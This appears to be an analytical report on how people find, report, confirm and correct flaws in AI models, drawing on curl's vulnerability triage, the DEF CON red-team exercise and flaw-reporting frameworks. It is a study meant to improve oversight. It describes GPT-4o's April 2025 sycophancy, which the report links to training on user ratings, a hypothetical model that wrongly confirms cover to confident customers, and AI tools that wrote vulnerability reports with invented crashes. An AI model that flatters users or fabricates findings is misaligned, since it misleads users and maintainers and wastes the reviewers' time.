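Steering can mislead too, because a model may have more than one route to the same answer. In the paper's smallest example, two parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Someone who switches off A sees no change and may conclude that A does nothing. Keeping only A reproduces the output, and so does keeping only B, so two reviewers could report different explanations that each seem complete. Forcing A on while the input is off reveals its effect, because the output turns on. Petra should therefore try strengthening a feature in a neutral conversation as well as weakening it in a bad one.

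Many of these checks take little compute, and several baselines need only a single run of the model. The paper does not require these checks for exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with ideas. Browsing is a reasonable way to explore, as long as users treat what they find as ideas to test.

### What helps novices

The mistakes in these studies are partly due to the tools. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who used InterpretML read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people who used SHAP. In the apartment experiments, a short warning about the unusual layout removed the disadvantage of seeing the calculation. A feature browser could similarly note that a feature is also active in thousands of harmless conversations.

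Good training may also help. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners, most of whom successfully used a new explanation tool to answer questions, though they struggled with some of the underlying statistics. The paper argues that every interpretability tool should come with a well-designed tutorial, even for experienced users. An ordinary tutorial may not help much, since the participants in *Interpreting Interpretability* had one and few of them understood the charts. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a study by Kulesza and co-authors in which people became better at debugging a model after they understood more accurately how it worked.

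In his doctoral thesis, *Visual, Interactive Deep Model Debugging*, Spinner (2024) argues that developers underuse explanation methods because they have to leave their normal work to use them. He adds that the methods often expose an error without connecting it to a cause. The thesis presents three visual systems meant to solve these problems, one of which lets developers explore a network's parts and the data that passes through them.

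An AI agent could run the checks that a novice does not know about or has no time for. Karvonen and colleagues' agents edited prompts to investigate a behaviour, at a cost of $1 to $2. At that price, testing Petra's 21 suspicious features would cost at most about $42, while testing them herself would take seven hours. The agent could also run the shuffled searches automatically and show her only the features that passed.

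This would help most with false findings, because the checks follow fixed rules. An agent is less certain to help a novice find more real flaws, since AuditBench's agent left useful tools unused and followed misleading evidence. Petra might also accept the agent's verdict as readily as the data scientists accepted their charts. Researchers could test this by planting an obvious error in an agent's report and counting how many users notice it.

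### What domain experts notice

Even a perfect explanation of the X-ray model would show only that it relies on a mark in the corner of the image. To identify the flaw, someone would still have to know that the mark is a hospital's tag with no medical meaning. Adebayo and colleagues write that deciding whether a pattern is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. A radiologist would recognise the tag at once, while an interpretability specialist might mistake it for part of the scan.

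The apartment experiments also show the value of ordinary knowledge. One of the unusual apartments, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, so the researchers knew its selling price. People without a model estimated that price better than people with one, and those who could see the model's calculation did worst. The model did help with typical apartments. Laypeople apparently knew something about unusual apartments that the model didn't capture, and its prediction drew them away from that knowledge.

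This suggests that a claims handler who checks Petra's model should write down what the policy covers before seeing the model's answer or any explanation of it. Participants in the third apartment experiment did something similar, and seeing the calculation no longer put them at a disadvantage.

People can use what they know to defend a model as well as to question it. One survey participant in *Interpreting Interpretability* thought it made sense for the model to predict higher earnings for widowed people, because they are more likely to inherit assets. Another looked at the importance of marital status in the model and questioned whether a lender should prefer married people to single ones. An insurance claims handler could likewise excuse a model's wrong answer by imagining an exception in the policy. Asking them to find the clause that supports the answer would make this harder.

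Domain experts and interpretability specialists may therefore find more flaws working together than separately. Suppose a specialist has a 50 per cent chance of looking in the right place but only a 10 per cent chance of recognising what they see as a flaw. For a claims handler, the chances are 10 and 80 per cent. Working alone, the specialist finds the flaw 5 per cent of the time and the claims handler 8 per cent, so at least one of them finds it about 13 per cent of the time. If the specialist chooses where to look and the claims handler judges the answers, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. It would take about four specialists and four claims handlers, all working separately, to do as well.

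## From a reported finding to a confirmed and corrected flaw

After a reviewer reports a flaw, someone else has to spend time confirming and correcting it. If a few people have to check every report, the number of confirmed flaws may depend more on how many hours they have than on how many reviewers are searching. A well-documented example is curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, which has billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the vulnerability reports the project receives.

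### From worthless reports to good ones

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project handled vulnerability reports in 2025 (a CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities). People submitted reports privately through HackerOne, and several members of a team of seven experienced maintainers checked whether each problem was real, which could take hours or days. They dismissed most reports quickly and moved ordinary bugs to a public list. If a report looked promising, they questioned the reporter and ran any code meant to reproduce the problem. If the vulnerability was real, they agreed on its severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch, partly to check that they had understood the problem.

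That year, many people began sending in AI-written reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. About 20 per cent of the year's reports were worthless AI output of this kind, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), and by early July only about 5 per cent had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. That 5 per cent is close to the share of submissions that qualified for payment at Google, Facebook and GitHub.

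Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours. With 20 reports for every real vulnerability, the team spent roughly 30 to 240 person-hours checking reports to find each one. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all the time a volunteer had for curl that week.

The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. By April, worthless reports had almost disappeared and 15 to 16 per cent of reports described real vulnerabilities, even though reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Better AI models probably explain much of the improvement, since people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Ending the payments may also have discouraged some bad reports.

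Confirmed vulnerabilities increased too. Curl's bounty programme led to 81 between 2019 and July 2025. Stenberg reported in the 16 October 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that a single release that month, six weeks after the previous one, came with 24. People had already examined curl's code unusually closely, so this is good evidence that giving many people a capable tool can expose flaws that earlier reviewers missed. The tool made each reviewer more likely to find something and also attracted more reviewers, but we can't separate these effects using curl's figures.

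### The 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner

In November 2026, curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to scan important open-source projects. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
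| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11 per cent of the 45 findings were vulnerabilities, but 41 (91 per cent) were real defects. Linus's law is about defects, so by that measure the scanner did very well. A low share of confirmed vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily mean a high share of false findings. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

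The finding that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Some of the other patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study a long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the findings arrived, 11 of the bugs still had no fix.

Stenberg also points out that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into. This can be valuable, since ordinary use did not expose Heartbleed either, but many of these problems depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings as low severity. But Anthropic had found a high-severity vulnerability in curl shortly before, so AI-assisted searches can also find serious problems (*Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026).

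Another 25 findings arrived in early December. The maintainers put them all aside until after the next release, for which they already had 19 vulnerabilities to publish (*Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026).

### How checking time limits confirmed flaws

Suppose a team has H hours a week for checking, each report takes h hours, R reports arrive each week, and a share v of them are valid. The number of flaws it confirms each week is

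confirmed = v × min(R, H/h)

The team has 60 hours a week and needs 6 hours to check a report, so it can check ten reports a week. If 15 per cent are valid, it confirms an average of 1.5 flaws a week. If 70 reports arrive each week, it still confirms 1.5 flaws, and the queue grows by 60 reports. Doubling the number of reviewers, and with it the number of reports, makes the queue grow faster. It may also reduce the number of confirmed flaws, because false findings can keep increasing with the number of reviewers after true ones have levelled off. If that lowers the valid share to 5 per cent, the team confirms an average of one flaw every two weeks.

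The chance that a report leads to a confirmed flaw, the last factor in the five-step product, therefore depends on how many other people submit reports. In this example, the team has time for only one report in seven.

The imbalance can be extreme because AI has made reports cheap to produce. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times the cost of the scan, not counting any fixes.

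Better reports do not always save time. Stenberg (2026) notes in *ignore the slop* that AI tools now often supply code that reproduces the problem, which used to be a hard part of a reporter's work. But the reports run to hundreds of lines, and a plausible one takes longer to assess than obvious nonsense. People who run the same tools also send duplicates, which someone has to recognise even when the wording differs.

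In October 2026, when it was receiving about ten reports a day, the curl project tried to increase H by making all reports of low or medium severity public from the start, so that anyone could help assess them and write fixes. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a known weakness. He judges the risk acceptable because the most serious reports will stay private.

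A month later, volunteers were choosing bugs from the public list and proposing fixes, and more than 200 people had contributed code to curl in 2026, a record (*Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026). The new policy may have helped, though Stenberg thinks AI tools also gave many newcomers the confidence to contribute. The volunteers' work supports Raymond's view that many people can debug in parallel. But Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing contributions, and the project allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

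GitHub split its bug bounty programme into a public and a private one after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Private programmes usually accept reports only from invited researchers. This raises the share of valid reports, but it can exclude newcomers who would notice flaws that the regulars miss.

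Maintainers also have less time to respond. Anthropic used to give them 90 days before it published a vulnerability, but its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for the most serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers can find the same flaws with similar tools, but small teams then have to fix flaws faster with the same staff.

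### What users noticed in GPT-4o

Many people already find flaws in AI models without seeing inside them, so wider access to interpretability tools helps only if it improves on what they achieve. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows that users can quickly expose a conspicuous flaw, and that a company can release one after its own testers have noticed something off.

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Before release, it did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and decided to trust the favourable results (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

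OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognized the problem from user feedback and its own monitoring. That night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also links the reversal to user complaints.

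Users could expose this flaw within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations. A flaw that appeared only when a customer misquoted an insurance policy would have drawn far fewer complaints. The flaw they did report was also unusually easy to correct, because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version.

Users probably also helped cause the flaw. OpenAI had started using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training, and it believes the ratings favoured agreeable answers. The people who tried the update before release also judged it by whether they liked it, which is a poor way to detect flattery. Many reviewers can therefore make a flaw worse if the developer asks them the wrong question.

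In terms of the five steps, the expert testers looked in the right place and partly recognised the flaw, but nobody confirmed it. An interpretability tool might have turned their vague impression into evidence strong enough to delay the release. An ordinary test for sycophancy, which OpenAI promised to add afterwards, might have done the same. An interpretability tool would justify its cost in a case like this only if it revealed something the simpler test misses.

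### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a public exercise in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House article, calls it the first public event of its kind. The participants had only black-box access. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models (OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*). The organisers set 21 challenges on subjects such as bias and security, and participants exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations (Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*).

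Each person therefore had about eight conversations. If these were spread evenly, each combination of model and challenge had about 104 conversations. That much repetition is useful for estimating how often a known kind of failure occurs, but less useful for discovering new kinds. People knew from the challenges where to look, which probably helped them find the expected flaws, much as instructions helped code reviewers.

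The counts measure participation, so they don't show how many distinct flaws the participants found. A hundred people might all have reported the same one.

In a later DEF CON exercise, the organisers asked for flaws that were missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model is supposed to do (CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*). Participants and judges could compare the model's behaviour with the card, so they had less reason to disagree about what counted as a flaw.

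### Where to report a model flaw

Petra, the developer at the insurance broker, would have no organised event to send her report to. In 2025, more than 30 AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a better system for reporting AI flaws. Longpre described the existing one as "a little bit of the Wild West" (MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*).

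Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* explains that the researchers wanted a standard report form and rules for acting in good faith. They also wanted legal protection, often called a safe harbour, for people who investigate flaws. Without it, a company might ban or sue someone for testing its model in ways its terms forbid. The researchers also proposed a way to coordinate disclosure between companies. HackerOne, which supported the proposal, points out that the same flaw can affect models from several developers.

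By 2026, parts of this system existed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three accepted anonymous reports, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most had a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or how the reporter had accessed it, although developers need both to reproduce a problem.

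The developers' channels mainly covered security vulnerabilities, though one of OpenAI's covered safety incidents. Petra's flaw might fit neither category, because it involves no attacker and may not have harmed anyone yet. The researchers found that even people who study AI flaws often did not know where to report them.

Longpre and colleagues also built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, which accepts any kind of flaw. It has six required fields and can send one report to many recipients. When they released it in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations were receiving its reports (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

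FLARE-AI should save reporters a lot of time, since they say that informing a dozen organisations separately can take a day or more. But it could also multiply the checking, because twelve organisations that each spend two hours on the same report spend 24 hours altogether. One coordinating body could check the behaviour first and share the result, leaving each developer to test only its own models. Otherwise, AI companies may end up with queues of reports like curl's.

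Some evaluators have adopted their own disclosure rules. Transluce published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. Under the policy, Transluce normally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and makes the vulnerability public within 60 days. It decides case by case how to disclose behavioural flaws, such as sycophancy, because developers may have no specific fix for them.

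Governments have concentrated on incidents, events that have already caused harm. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires reports of incidents involving high-risk systems. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* that the Linux Foundation has presented SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses. Legal protection has progressed less. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American state bills on advanced AI and found that none had a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI.

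### What a checkable report contains

A report based on an interpretability tool makes two separate claims, one about what the model does and another about what happens inside it. The person who checks it needs enough detail to test both. Petra's report might contain the following, with invented results:

| Part of the report | What Petra would write |
|---|---|
| Flaw | The model confirms flood cover to confident customers, though the policy excludes floods |
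| Model version | The exact release of the original model, her further training, and the settings and standing instructions she used |
| Prompts | Every prompt and the number of runs, with wrong answers in 24 of 30 confident versions and 2 of 30 neutral ones |
| Tool version | The SAE's release, the layer and feature number, the model it was trained on, and how many features she searched |
| Intervention | The direction she changed, by how much and at which layer, with a random direction of equal size for comparison |
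| Behavioural confirmation | On new prompts, wrong answers fell from 23 of 30 to 6 of 30, and the model still agreed with customers who were right |

The recipient should start with the prompts, since anyone who can run the model can test them without the tool. If the behaviour recurs but the intervention has no effect, the flaw is still real and only Petra's explanation has failed, so the recipient should record separate verdicts on the flaw and the explanation. It is also safer to judge duplicates by behaviour, because two people might blame different features for the same flaw.

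Petra has to say how often the flaw appears, so that the recipient knows how many runs to try before rejecting the report. If a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time, the recipient needs 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. She should also start the report with a short summary in her own words, as Stenberg says good reports of AI findings do.

The recipient may also need the weights of her altered model to check the intervention, but she trained that model on customers' emails and may not be allowed to share it. She should first try the same prompts on the original model. If the flaw appears there too, the recipient can check everything without her version. If the model is closed, only the developer or someone the developer has given white-box access can check the claim about internal activity.

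### Correcting a model that others have copied

When curl's maintainers fix a vulnerability, they release a new version, and users have to install it. The maintainers also adapt fixes for older versions that people still use. For the release planned for December 2026, this meant applying 43 patches to three older versions.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights too, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded or change the models built from them. Petra's training altered the original weights, so if she replaced her model with the corrected one, she would lose what hers had learned from the firm's emails. She would probably have to repeat that training on the corrected model and then test the result, because the emails might bring the flaw back.

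She also has to hear about the correction. Suppose 1,000 organisations have adapted the same model, 30 per cent of them learn of the flaw, and half of those act on it. Even after the developer corrects the original, 850 of the adapted models still have the flaw. A website that hosts models could help by showing a warning on the page of every model that lists the flawed one as its source. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through further training.

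A standing instruction, such as telling the model to check the policy before it answers, is easier to distribute than new weights. The developer could publish the instruction with the report, and Petra could add it in minutes. Each organisation would still have to test it on its own version of the model.

Many copies of an open-weight model will never be corrected, so anyone who publishes a flaw in one has to consider who would benefit from knowing about it. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help people cause serious harm, especially when nobody can feasibly patch the model. Publishing Petra's flaw would be much safer. A dishonest customer might try to exploit it, but other insurers could use her prompts to test their own models.
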